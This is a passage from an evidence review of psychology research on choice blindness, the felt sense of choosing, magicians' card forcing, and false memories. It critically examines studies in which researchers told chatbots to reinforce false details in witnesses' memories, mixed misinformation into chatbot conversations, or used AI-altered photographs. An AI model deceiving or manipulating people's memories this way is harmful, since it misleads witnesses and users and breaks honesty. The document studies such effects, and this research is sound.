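Participants gave their exact original rating for 46% of the faces, whether or not the computer had changed it. They did so for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had noticed, a difference that was not statistically significant. They gave the false rating for only about 3% of the changed faces. The paper's title concerns whether poor memory is sufficient for choice blindness, but the results bear more directly on whether it is necessary, and they suggest that it isn't. People left false ratings uncorrected even when they could still give the true ones. This experiment cannot rule out that some of them rated the face again and arrived at the same number. Those who did remember their rating either didn't compare it with the number on the screen, or noticed the difference and didn't report it.

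There were already signs that many people notice a switch but say nothing. In the Singapore experiment, 12 of the 32 participants reported a switch as it happened. Another 12 described switches afterwards, when Taya and colleagues asked a general question about problems with the task, before mentioning switches themselves. Seven of the 12 who reported a switch during the task didn't comment on a later one.

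Grassi and colleagues ran two experiments to measure covert detection, in which people notice a switch but don't report it. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer switched eight of their choices. They looked at each switched picture for five seconds before explaining it, and reported 56.4% of the switches at the time. The researchers then told them about the switches and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs. Participants picked out 83% of the switches they had not reported and only about 3% of the other pairs, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. The ten people who had reported nothing during the experiment identified as many switches as everyone else, and nine of them said they had assumed the false pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. If they knew they had not chosen it, they were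 playing along rather than confabulating.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that people in choice blindness studies detect the switches but are reluctant to report them. But people took the memory test after learning about the switches. Suppose a woman chose a beach, was shown a forest instead, and explained that choice without noticing the switch. When she later sees the two pictures side by side, she remembers talking about the forest but prefers the beach, and infers that they were switched. She could use the same reasoning to recognize an unswitched pair as genuine, so the low rate of false alarms doesn't rule out this explanation. The d′ of 2.7 shows that people could identify the switches by the end, but not when they became aware of them.

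Participants' answers before the researchers revealed anything are better evidence. When asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 mentioned the switches. Most of these 30 had probably objected to at least one switch during the experiment, but at least three were among the ten who had not objected to any. So people do sometimes notice a switch without saying so at the time. It is harder to tell how often this happens, because someone who noticed only the last of eight switches would give the same answer as someone who noticed them all. The claim that up to 80% of participants showed covert detection has a similar weakness, since it counts everyone who left even one switch unreported.

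The second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces, fits the conclusion less well. Participants reported 60% of the switches at the time, and later identified only 29% of the rest. They may have missed most of the switches they didn't report. But they also failed to identify 47% of the switches they had reported aloud, so failing to identify a switch later does not reliably show that a person missed it at the time.

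It is possible to make a rough correction for this. Let n be the share of unreported switches that people noticed. Suppose that they later identified these as often as the switches they had reported, which was 52.7% of the time, and that they picked the unnoticed ones only as often as they wrongly picked genuine pairs, which was 8.7%. Then

0.294 = 0.527n + 0.087(1 − n)

and n is about 0.47. The same calculation for the colour photographs gives 0.96. On these assumptions, people noticed nearly all of the unreported switches between colour photographs but only about half of those between faces. The figure for faces could be too low, because reporting a switch aloud probably helps people remember it. Both figures could be too high if people worked out some of the switches afterwards. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that 65.5% of unreported switches were covert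 detections, an average that describes neither the photographs nor the faces.

The pupil measurements don't show whether people noticed the switches that they neither reported nor identified later, because the two experiments gave different results. With colour photographs, pupils did not widen by a statistically significant amount on those trials, though there were only 16 of them. With faces, the widening was significant, which could mean either that people noticed the switch and forgot it or that they never consciously noticed it.

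Grassi and colleagues' results for faces are the closest match to the 2005 experiment, but that experiment used sleight of hand and only three switches per person, whereas theirs used a screen and eight switches. Even in their first experiment, only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first switch. They accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, although they see no reason why only people using computers would notice a switch without saying so. The original figure of 13% almost certainly underestimates how many switches people noticed, but nobody knows by how much.

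### Attitude change among people who noticed something

In the Swedish experiments, the tablet switched answers at random, so the switches caused the attitude shifts found a week later, whether or not participants had noticed them. Strandberg and colleagues didn't test whether people noticed a switch without saying so, and some of those they count as accepting a false answer may well have seen that it was wrong. There may have been fewer such people than in a card experiment, because pressing a button is easier than accusing an experimenter of a trick.

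Noticing a switch may not have fully protected people. In the second experiment, among participants who had to argue and eventually corrected a false answer, those who spent longer on that answer shifted further towards it. Strandberg and colleagues had the impression that many of them began defending the false answer before going back to correct it. But people with weaker views might both take longer and shift more, so the delay itself may not have caused the shift. Such shifts also don't always last. In Singapore, the switches changed how attractive people found the faces on the same day, but the effect had gone among the 25 people who rated them again about two weeks later.

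People who notice a false answer may still not realize that something is influencing them. On the streets of Buenos Aires, the people who saw that an answer was wrong thought they had made a mistake, and none of them suspected a trick. In New York, nobody voiced any suspicion, even when the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. Many participants in the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues also blamed their own mistakes. People who do this have no reason to watch for a change in their views, or to look for an outside cause if they find one.

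Some of the Swedish participants may also have forgotten what they used to think, and so seen no change to explain. It is unclear whether they did, because when Strandberg and colleagues followed up a week later, they asked people only for their current views, not what they had originally answered. Those whose views had shifted may instead have remembered their earlier opinion and known that they had changed their minds.

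## Can people be led to misjudge whether a choice was their own?

Someone who defends a switched answer is wrong about what she chose, but people can also know what they chose and be wrong about whether the choice was theirs. Psychologists have led people to feel that they intended something another person did, and to disown things they had done by themselves.

### How people come to feel that they willed something

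In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) argued that the feeling of willing an action, such as raising an arm, is an inference, although it seems direct. On their theory, people have this feeling when a thought about the action comes shortly before it (priority), the thought fits the action (consistency), and nothing else seems to have caused the action (exclusivity).

Wegner and Wheatley ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day, thinking that a certain branch is about to move, and then seeing it move. If this happened twice, most people would begin to feel that they were moving the branch. They would lose the feeling if the branch moved before they thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if they noticed a lumberjack pulling at it. Wegner and Wheatley believe that we are in much the same position with our own arms and legs.

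The inference can be mistaken, because something else may have caused both the thought and the action. Suppose a man's phone shows him an offer from a café as he walks past. He thinks of coffee, goes in, and feels that he decided to. The offer may have made him think of coffee, and that thought may have led him inside. Or the offer may have triggered a habit that would have led him inside whatever he was thinking. On this theory, he would feel the same in both cases. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that people infer their reasons, and Wegner and Wheatley extended the argument to the sense of agency.

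The main rival theory, described in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, is that the brain predicts what a movement will feel and look like, and a match between prediction and sensation produces the sense of agency. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, points out that inference after the fact cannot easily explain why people feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves, and concludes that a full account needs both prediction and inference. But choosing a playing card or an opinion involves little movement to predict, so people probably rely more on inference for those choices.

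### The I Spy experiment

To test their theory, Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people feel they had intended something somebody else had done. Each of 51 students sat opposite an accomplice posing as another student. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved it in slow circles, which moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. About every 30 seconds, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

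The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four occasions the accomplice had secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students rated these forced stops as more intentional when they had heard the word 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than at the other two times, as the priority condition predicts. Forced stops had an average rating of 52 overall, compared with 56 for stops the accomplice had left to the student, so students barely distinguished forced stops from their own.

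The evidence for the timing effect is weak. The accomplice often could not force the stop, so there were only 27 to 40 usable ratings at each time, and just eight students gave ratings at all four times. The effect was narrowly statistically significant (p was about 0.03). Students also gave an average rating of 56 to stops they really had made, which suggests that sharing a mouse left them unsure throughout. The experiment may have shifted people's guesses in a confusing situation without making them certain of something false.

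The students' thoughts may also have played a part in the forced stops. Wegner and Wheatley found that hearing a toy named did not draw students towards it when they had control of the cursor. The cursor stopped an average of 7.60 cm from a toy they had just heard named, compared with 7.83 cm from toys when the word referred to something not in the picture. But students said in interviews that they often searched the picture for the toy. A student who was looking for the swan and felt the cursor heading towards it may have stopped resisting, or helped a little.

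According to the philosophical paper *Conscious intention*, the experiment appears to show that people can think they intend an action that they do not intend. But the students were moving the mouse with somebody else, and may only have felt that they had contributed to a joint stop that suited them. This more modest reading fits the results equally well.

There appears to be no published exact replication. Related experiments support the general idea, though some are by Wegner or his collaborators. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found that people were more likely to think they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the researchers had first led them to think badly of the victim. Results are less consistent when the hint is hidden. In 2007 Katrin Linser and Thomas Goschke reported that images flashed too briefly to see could make people overestimate their control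 over events they could not affect. In one of two later experiments, hints changed people's sense of control only if they were visible, and in the other they had no significant effect.

### Forced cards and stimulated brains

Magicians use the term "forcing" for getting a spectator to choose a particular card while believing the choice is free. In *Influencing choice without awareness*, Olson, Amlani and colleagues (2015) had a magician flip through a deck in front of people and ask them to choose a card. The magician made one card easier to see than the rest. He influenced 98% of the choices, and only 9% of participants noticed.

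Someone choosing from 52 cards at random would pick that card about 2% of the time, so the magician changed the choices of about 96 out of 100 people. At least 87 of those 96 did not say they had noticed. Unlike in most research on influence, almost anyone who chose the card and called the choice free was wrong about the influence. Some may have suspected a trick but been too polite to mention it, as in the choice blindness experiments. Others may have given an accurate reason, such as having seen that card best, without realising that the magician had arranged this.

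Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose*, asked spectators how freely they had chosen a card. They gave similar ratings to forced cards and other cards, even when the magician had practically handed them the card. In a laboratory version, factors that strongly affected people's choices modestly changed their ratings, so people were not completely unaware of those factors.

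Other forces are much weaker. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) laid four cards face down in a row and asked people to push one forward. Because the third card from the left is easy to reach, 52% chose it, compared with the 25% expected if position made no difference. So about half of those who chose it would probably have done so anyway. People seemed unaware that position had mattered, but fewer chose the third card when the researchers reminded them that they were making a decision, without mentioning the influence of position.

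Images that people cannot consciously see have smaller effects still. In *Unconscious manipulation of free choice in humans* (2006), participants chose freely between two responses after a hidden image had favoured one of them. They gave the favoured response in at most 60% of trials, so the image accounted for about one in six of those responses. *A framework for using magic to study the mind* also contrasts small subliminal effects with the large effects of forcing. Magicians have more influence because they control what the spectator plainly sees.

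Researchers have also tried to influence choices by stimulating the brain. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces a brief electric current in the brain beneath it. In 1992 Joaquim Brasil-Neto, Mark Hallett and colleagues stimulated the area that controls movement while people chose whether to move their left or right index finger. People tended to move the finger on the side opposite the stimulation, especially when they responded quickly, but still felt that they were choosing. Wegner and Wheatley note, however, that the researchers did not report in detail how they had assessed this feeling.

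The bias itself is also uncertain, because Hallett and two other colleagues failed to find it in a study published in 2003. In 2010 a different group stimulated the left parietal cortex, an area further back in the brain, and right-handed people became more likely to reach for objects with their left hand. So stimulation can affect which hand people use, at least in some tasks, but this is weak evidence that it can do so without changing their sense of agency.

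### Disowning one's own choices

If people feel less responsible for an action when another cause is apparent, then inventing such a cause should make them disown what they do. Facilitated communication is a real example. Helpers steadied the hands of people with communication disorders at a keyboard, believing they were helping these people type their own messages, but the messages came from the helpers.

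Wegner and Valerie Fuller imitated this in laboratory experiments, which Wegner and Wheatley summarise. They asked students to sense the unconscious finger movements of a partner, whose fingers rested on top of theirs, and to press "yes" or "no" on the partner's behalf. The students heard easy questions, such as whether Washington is the capital of the United States, and thought the partner could hear them too, but the partner was an accomplice who heard nothing. The students still gave the right answer 87% of the time, and credited the partner with 37% of the influence on their answers.

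In 2016 Jay Olson, Amir Raz and two colleagues told 60 people that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The scanner was a sham. Participants lay in it and chose arbitrary numbers in two tasks. In one the machine appeared to guess their number, and in the other it appeared to put the number into their heads. A conjuring trick produced both effects. When participants thought the machine was influencing them, they felt less control over their choices and took longer to make them. Some said that an unknown source had directed them towards particular numbers. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study.

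Some participants may have reported what the researchers had led them to expect. Their slower choices are harder to explain this way, but participants who expected a machine to supply a number may well have waited for it. The experiment does show that people can confidently report an influence that does not exist. This is another reason for studies of slanted AI assistants to include a group that uses a neutral assistant.

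### What believing "I chose it" does

Whether people think they made a choice also affects how much they like what they chose. Psychologists have long observed that people rate an option more highly after choosing it, but this could happen even if choosing did not change their preferences. Suppose a woman slightly prefers Greece to Portugal but rates both 5 out of 8 as holiday destinations. She will tend to choose Greece, and if she then rates it 6, she may only be expressing the preference she already had. As *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains, researchers can avoid this problem by having people choose blindly, because a blind choice cannot reflect a preference.

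Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan used this method in 2010. They led people to believe that they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see consciously, when they were really choosing at random. Participants later rated the "chosen" destinations higher if they thought they had made the choice themselves, but not if they thought a computer had made it. In both cases, the selection gave no information about which destination suited them, so the difference came from who or what they believed had made the choice.

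Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, found a similar effect with faces. Twenty people rated 240 computer-generated faces. They then had to pick the face they preferred from pairs that flashed for a hundredth of a second, but each flash actually showed two copies of an unrelated face. Two faces they had rated equally then appeared, with a frame around the one they had supposedly picked. Their ratings of the "picked" faces rose, but ratings did not rise when the researchers asked other participants to pick the face they did not prefer, or the rounder one.

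In the last of these experiments, the researchers told 22 new participants after the choices, in writing and with diagrams, that their picks had been random. The "picked" faces still gained in the second round of ratings. But the difference between "picked" and rejected faces was no longer statistically significant, at about 0.4 standard deviations compared with about 0.7 in the first experiment. With so few people, the explanation could have removed nearly half the effect or none of it. Nakamura and Kawabata acknowledge that they did not include a comparison group that received no explanation. Their results suggest, but don't establish, that people may keep a preference even after learning that it began with a choice they never really made.

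### Believing that an AI has predicted the choice

Believing that an AI has predicted their choice can also change what people choose. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's problem. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contained $1. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 if it had predicted they would take only that box and nothing if it had predicted they would take both.

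Causal reasoning favors taking both boxes, because the contents were fixed by the time participants chose and taking both always paid a dollar more. But someone who trusts the predictor may treat her own choice as evidence about what is in Box B. If she takes only Box B, the AI probably foresaw it and the money is there. On this evidential reasoning, if the predictor is right with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p dollars for taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars for taking both, so taking only Box B is better when p is above two-thirds.

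In the first study, 41% took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. In the second, the figures were 45% and 15%. Other participants in the second study first chatted with an AI model, which had instructions to make them feel understood and to end by claiming to know what they would do next. Of these, 42% took only Box B, so the conversation had no more effect than just mentioning an AI. No AI predicted anything in either study. In the first, the program always "predicted" that people would take only Box B.

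Across both studies, an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39, with a plausible range from 2.45 to 4.70. This average combines odds ratios of about 2 in the first study and 4.3 in the second, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. Between 15% and 26% of people gave up the dollar even when a random device had supposedly filled the box, so the supposed prediction did not cause everyone in the AI groups who gave it up to do so. By the same arithmetic as for the cards, it accounts for a little over a third of them in the first study and about two-thirds in the second.

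Naito and Shirado attribute the effect to a shift towards evidential reasoning, but their data support this only partly. In the second study, participants thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which is below the two-thirds needed for taking one box to earn more on average. People who took one box had about as much confidence in the AI as people who took both. Some said they took one box because they expected the AI to predict the cautious choice of taking both. But if the AI had predicted that, Box B would have been empty and they would have earned nothing. Although these participants had passed a comprehension test, they were either confused or trying to outwit the AI, rather than reasoning evidentially.

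Other predictors have similar effects. In the third study, 303 people read about three everyday situations, including one in which a company had already decided whether to hire them by predicting whether they would attend interviews elsewhere. They made the choice equivalent to taking one box in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when human experts did. In a similar experiment from 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told students that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that this was not a genuine Newcomb problem, partly because participants had little time to think. The same doubt applies to anyone who chose quickly in the new studies.

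In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share of this group taking only Box B fell but was still 30.6% in the last round, about twice the 15.3% in the random groups of the second study. Naito and Shirado say that the effect persisted despite the AI's repeated failures, and that its predictions became self-fulfilling as more people took both boxes. But the AI was wrong only when someone took one box, so many participants saw few failures or none. And people who keep finding Box B empty have reason to take the dollar in Box A, whatever they think of the AI.

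The influence in these experiments was mostly in plain view. Participants knew that an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, though they could not have known that there was no prediction. Many who gave up the dollar mentioned the prediction when asked how the AI had influenced them, and one wrote that it had completely changed their strategy, but the question assumed that the AI had influenced them. Naito and Shirado suggest that a prediction may shape decisions without conscious awareness, but they did not test this. The results show that a supposed prediction can change what people choose, perhaps more so with systems that really do predict choices, but they do not show covert influence.

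## Can people's memories of events, past opinions and the source of ideas be changed?

Participants in the prediction experiments knew, while they were choosing, that an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, but they might not have remembered this a month later. People can lose awareness of an influence by misremembering what happened, forgetting what they used to think, mistaking someone else's idea for their own, or forgetting the influence itself. Psychologists have studied memory for events the longest, and much of what they found also applies to the other three.

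### How false details get into memories of events

In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit" instead. A week later, they asked whether the students had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group. By the same reasoning as for the essays about the toll, the word "smashed" probably caused about nine of the 16 false reports.

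Hundreds of experiments followed, some of which *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews. Typically, people watch an event, receive false information about it, and then try to recall what they saw. Many recall the false information, such as a yield sign where there had been a stop sign. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. It is stronger when the false information arrives after a long delay, perhaps because people are less likely to notice a discrepancy once their memory has faded. Repeating the false information also strengthens the effect. Even people with exceptionally accurate and detailed memories of their own lives were as susceptible as anyone else.

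One common explanation is that people make mistakes in source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from. According to this theory, as described in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), people infer the source from features of the memory, such as its visual detail, its apparent time and place, and whether they remember working something out. If these features don't settle the question, people go by how familiar the memory feels or how easily it comes to mind. A witness who reads about a brown jacket and pictures it may later mistake that mental image for a memory of seeing the jacket.

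Loftus and Palmer thought that the original memory and the later information merged into one. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza challenged this view in 1985. They showed people slides that included, for example, a hammer, and then gave some of them a text that mentioned a screwdriver instead. In the test, people had to choose between the hammer and a wrench, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the text. If the text had destroyed the memory of the hammer, its readers should have chosen the hammer less often than the other people did, but they chose it about as often. Later experiments of this kind found a small impairment on average, so false information may somewhat damage the original memory, but people mostly seem to add the false detail to what they remember or prefer it to the original.

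Some people may also report a false detail without remembering it, because they trust the text more than their own memory. Stephen Lindsay tested this in 1990 by telling participants, before the memory test, that the text had been wrong about the details they would be asked about. When the text and the slides were hard to tell apart in memory, people still reported some details that had appeared only in the text. Since they had been told not to trust the text on these details, they probably believed they had seen them in the slides.

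### Implanted childhood memories

Changing a detail in someone's memory is easier than making them remember an event that never happened. In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events. Relatives had supplied three of them, and the fourth was a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall at around age five. In later interviews, six people (25%) said they remembered the false event fully or partly. Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study with 123 people in 2023 and found a rate of 35%.

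Estimates of how often people form false memories depend on what researchers count as a memory. Someone may accept that an event happened because her mother says so, imagine what it was like, or feel that she is reliving it. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of students had developed false memories of committing a crime as teenagers, after three interviews that encouraged them to imagine it. Kimberley Wade and two colleagues reclassified the same students using criteria that separated remembering an event from only believing it happened, and found a rate of 26% to 30%. Most of the students no longer counted had come to believe they committed the crime, or had speculated about it, without clearly remembering it.

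Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied one set of criteria to interviews with 423 people from eight studies. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30.4% of these people had a false memory and another 23% accepted the event to some degree. A researcher could therefore report a rate of 30% or 53% from the same interviews, depending on whether acceptance counts. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal information and people were asked to imagine the event but not shown a photograph of it.

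Even the lower figures may include some real memories, because many children do get lost, and a parent may not remember it or may never have known. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin re-examined the reports from the 2023 replication and argued that some people counted as having a false memory may have been describing real occasions. They also found that many of these people recalled few of the suggested details with any confidence. These studies usually have no comparison group that is asked about the event without first being told it happened, so they cannot show how many people would have "remembered" it anyway.

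Belief may affect later behaviour more than vivid memory does. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this after initially denying it. These people ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches both soon afterwards and four months later. A person who avoids egg salad because of an illness she never had can sincerely give that illness as her reason, without mentioning that a researcher suggested it.

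In 2021 Aileen Oeberst and colleagues tested whether they could undo such memories. Over three interviews, they tried to implant memories of two childhood events that had not happened. By the third interview, people had false memories of 27% of the events under mild suggestion and 56% under heavy suggestion. The researchers then explained that a supposed memory may come from family stories or photographs, and a new interviewer later explained that repeated questioning can create false memories. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, roughly where they had been in the first interview. True memories were much less affected. A year later, after the researchers had revealed the deception, the rate of false memories was 5%.

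People may have rejected the false events partly because the new interviewer seemed to expect it, just as some may have accepted them to please the first interviewer. But the explanations did not identify the false events, so people had to work out themselves which memories to doubt. They rejected many of the false memories and kept most of the true ones, which suggests they still had some information about where the memories had come from.

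### False memories after talking to a chatbot

Implanting a false memory used to require a patient interviewer. Chan and colleagues tested whether an AI system could mislead witnesses in a single short conversation. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop and divided them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. Of these three groups, one answered in an online form, one answered in a chat window that displayed the same questions, and one talked with an AI chatbot that commented on each answer.

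The researchers instructed this chatbot to reinforce the false details. If someone agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers left their car, the chatbot confirmed this and explained why the car mattered. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this didn't match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. In the memory test, the participant reported having seen the tattoo.

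| Group | False details accepted at once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chat | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| AI chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of the answers about false details, although the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of people. On the first day, the group that used the AI chatbot gave over three times as many false answers as the group that had answered no questions beforehand. The number of false answers did not differ significantly between the scripted chat and the form, so the chatbot's comments probably mattered more than the chat window.

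Chan and colleagues emphasise that the number of false memories in the chatbot group stayed the same for a week. But the number in the comparison group almost doubled, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. The gap between the chatbot and online form groups fell by about half. The comparison group may have formed more false memories partly because the first memory test asked about the false details. Someone asked whether a robber had a tattoo may well think of a tattoo a week later.

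The results on confidence are also less clear than they seem. Chan and colleagues report that the chatbot group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the comparison group. But the comparison group averaged only 0.475 on a scale where any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1. People without false memories must therefore have counted as zero, so part of the difference arises because more people in the chatbot group had false memories.

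It is also unclear how many of these answers reflected memories. Participants thought they were talking to a police chatbot that appeared to have access to records of the crime, so they could reasonably have trusted it over their own recollection of a short video. Unlike Lindsay's participants, they were not warned before the test that some of what they had heard was false. The experiment also had no comparison group that received the same feedback from a human interviewer. Earlier research had found that confirmation from an interviewer strengthens false memories, so the experiment shows that an AI can use a known technique, but not that it does so better than a person would.

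### Later studies of AI and memory for events

Some of the same researchers found similar results with written material. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article about an election, drug development or shoplifting. Some then discussed it with a chatbot that mixed false statements with true ones, and others read a summary containing false statements. The rest used an honest chatbot, read an honest summary or did neither. The misleading chatbot led to the most false memories. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased them, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that this increase was not statistically significant.

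People who talked with the misleading chatbot were less confident about what they remembered than any other group. This differs from the result with the police chatbot. The lower confidence may mean that some of them noticed a conflict between the article and the conversation but couldn't resolve it. With 36 people in each group and a test on the same day, the experiment provides little evidence about how long the false memories would last.

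Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 photographs and, after a short game, a second set. For some people, the second set included 12 photographs that an AI tool had altered, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. Others saw AI-generated videos based on the original or altered photographs. The researchers then asked participants about the originals.

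People who had seen the originals twice gave false answers to 18.9% of the questions about those 12 photographs. The figure was 31.4% for people who had seen altered photographs and 38.7% for people who had seen videos made from them. The alterations therefore probably caused about 40% of the false answers in the altered-photograph group and about half in the video group. Participants knew that the second set had been filtered in some way, and each picture was labelled as enhanced, with no explanation of what had changed. Every group saw the label, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

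Everyone shown altered pictures had seen two versions of the same scene within minutes and had to remember which came first, which is a hard test of source monitoring. Some may also have misunderstood the task, because one of the sample questions was about military presence in "the picture" without specifying the original. A more realistic test would take place months after the event, when people had looked at the altered photograph many times and the original only once.

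The most useful replication so far, by a different group, is *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Looking for errors or watching footage from an officer's body camera largely reduced these effects. The study compared accurate AI reports with inaccurate ones, so it shows that the errors mattered, but not whether people would have trusted the same errors less in a report by a police officer.

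*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used an AI model to write a witness statement about a 36-second video of a robbery. An hour later, those who had used the model without special instructions judged the intruder more harshly than those whose model followed a protocol for interviewing witnesses. The paper concludes that working with the model subconsciously affects what people believe about events they remember. This conclusion is too strong, because the study had only 28 participants and no group that wrote without AI, so the difference could have come from either version of the model.

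Chatbots can also help people remember. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) reports that mock witnesses remembered more in a later interview if they had first given a brief account to a chatbot. Recalling an event early can strengthen the memory of it. Together, these studies suggest that the accuracy of what a chatbot tells a witness matters a great deal. There is little evidence yet that AI distorts memory in ways that misleading people and documents do not.

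### Misremembering what one used to think

When people's opinions change, their memory of the old opinion often changes too. In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students how much control students should have over the courses at their university. About a week later, the students wrote essays against their own position, which led many to change their views. Some then reported their current opinion, while others tried to recall their earlier answer. The recalled answers were closer to the new opinions than to the answers the students had first given.

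George Goethals and Richard Reckman found the same pattern in 1973, after discussions in which an accomplice changed high-school students' views about bussing pupils to integrate schools. The researchers had told the students that they would check the recollections for accuracy, so the students had little to gain by pretending they had always held their new opinion.

In two experiments published in 2018, Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams asked people whether they believed spanking is an effective form of discipline and, in a later session, had them read a text that argued for one side. Beliefs changed more when the text contradicted them than when it agreed with them. Participants then tended to remember their original belief as closer to their current one than it had been. How well or closely they had read the text did not explain this bias.

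Suppose a man rates the effectiveness of spanking at 7 out of 9, then lowers his rating to 4 after reading an article against it. If he remembers his first rating as 5, he will think the article moved him one point instead of three. If he remembers it as 4, he will think the article didn't change his opinion.

Someone who misreports her old opinion after an article changes her mind may not have forgotten it because of the article. Psychologist Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people reconstruct their past attitudes by starting from their present ones and asking whether they have any reason to think they have changed. Someone who always answers "the same as now" will appear to remember her old opinion until it changes. If an article changes it, the article will appear to have erased her memory, although she may never have been able to recall her original rating. To separate these explanations,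 researchers would need to know whether people could recall their earlier views just before reading the article.

A false record can have a stronger effect than reconstruction alone. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) applied the choice blindness procedure to people's statements about a film of a kidnapping. The 54 participants marked how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". The experimenters used removable stickers to switch three of each person's answers, discussed the answers with the participants, and then gave them a new questionnaire about the film.

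People accepted 39% of the switches. In the questionnaire, 68% of their answers on these points had moved in the direction of the switch, while only 19% of their unswitched answers had changed in any direction. Stille and colleagues call this memory blindness, meaning that people don't notice that their own report has been falsified and then adopt the false version as a memory.

As with the switched political answers, the average influence is smaller once the corrected switches are included. If the corrected answers later changed as often as the unswitched ones, close to four in ten of all the switched answers changed, about twice the rate for unswitched answers. The switches people accepted were also smaller on average than those they corrected (49 mm versus 60 mm on a 96 mm scale), so some may have concerned details they were already unsure about. The researchers also counted a move from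 "no" to "don't know" as a change towards a false "yes", though a witness who finds that her own statement contradicts her memory has good reason to become less certain.

Most people who corrected a false answer thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Their new marks were often slightly off, with 64% shifted from the original towards the false answer, 19% shifted away from it, and the rest matching the original exactly. The false answer may have influenced people even though they rejected it. Imprecise marking could explain part of this, though, because someone whose original mark was near the end of the line had room for a large error in only one direction.

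The final questionnaire came straight after the discussion, and people may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just said. Stille and colleagues accept that their results don't establish a lasting change in memory. In earlier experiments they describe, participants picked suspects from photographs, the researchers switched some of the choices, and the participants chose again a day later. Only 2 of 37 people picked someone different, and neither picked the person the switch had favoured. When other researchers switched people's answers about their own past misbehaviour, participants accepted only about 10% of the switches. False records seem to work better for details of a film than for facts about one's own life.

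### Whose idea was it?

A person can remember an idea accurately and still be wrong about who had it. To study this with AI, Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Each person produced 40 ideas of a few words and then wrote a sentence about each one. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it for ideas, they had to copy its text and could change it only by deleting words, so they knew at the time that the words came from the AI.

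About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on a solution, they had to say whether they had come up with the idea by themselves or with AI. The paper gives the percentage of correct answers for each combination, from which we can calculate how often people claimed the idea as their own.

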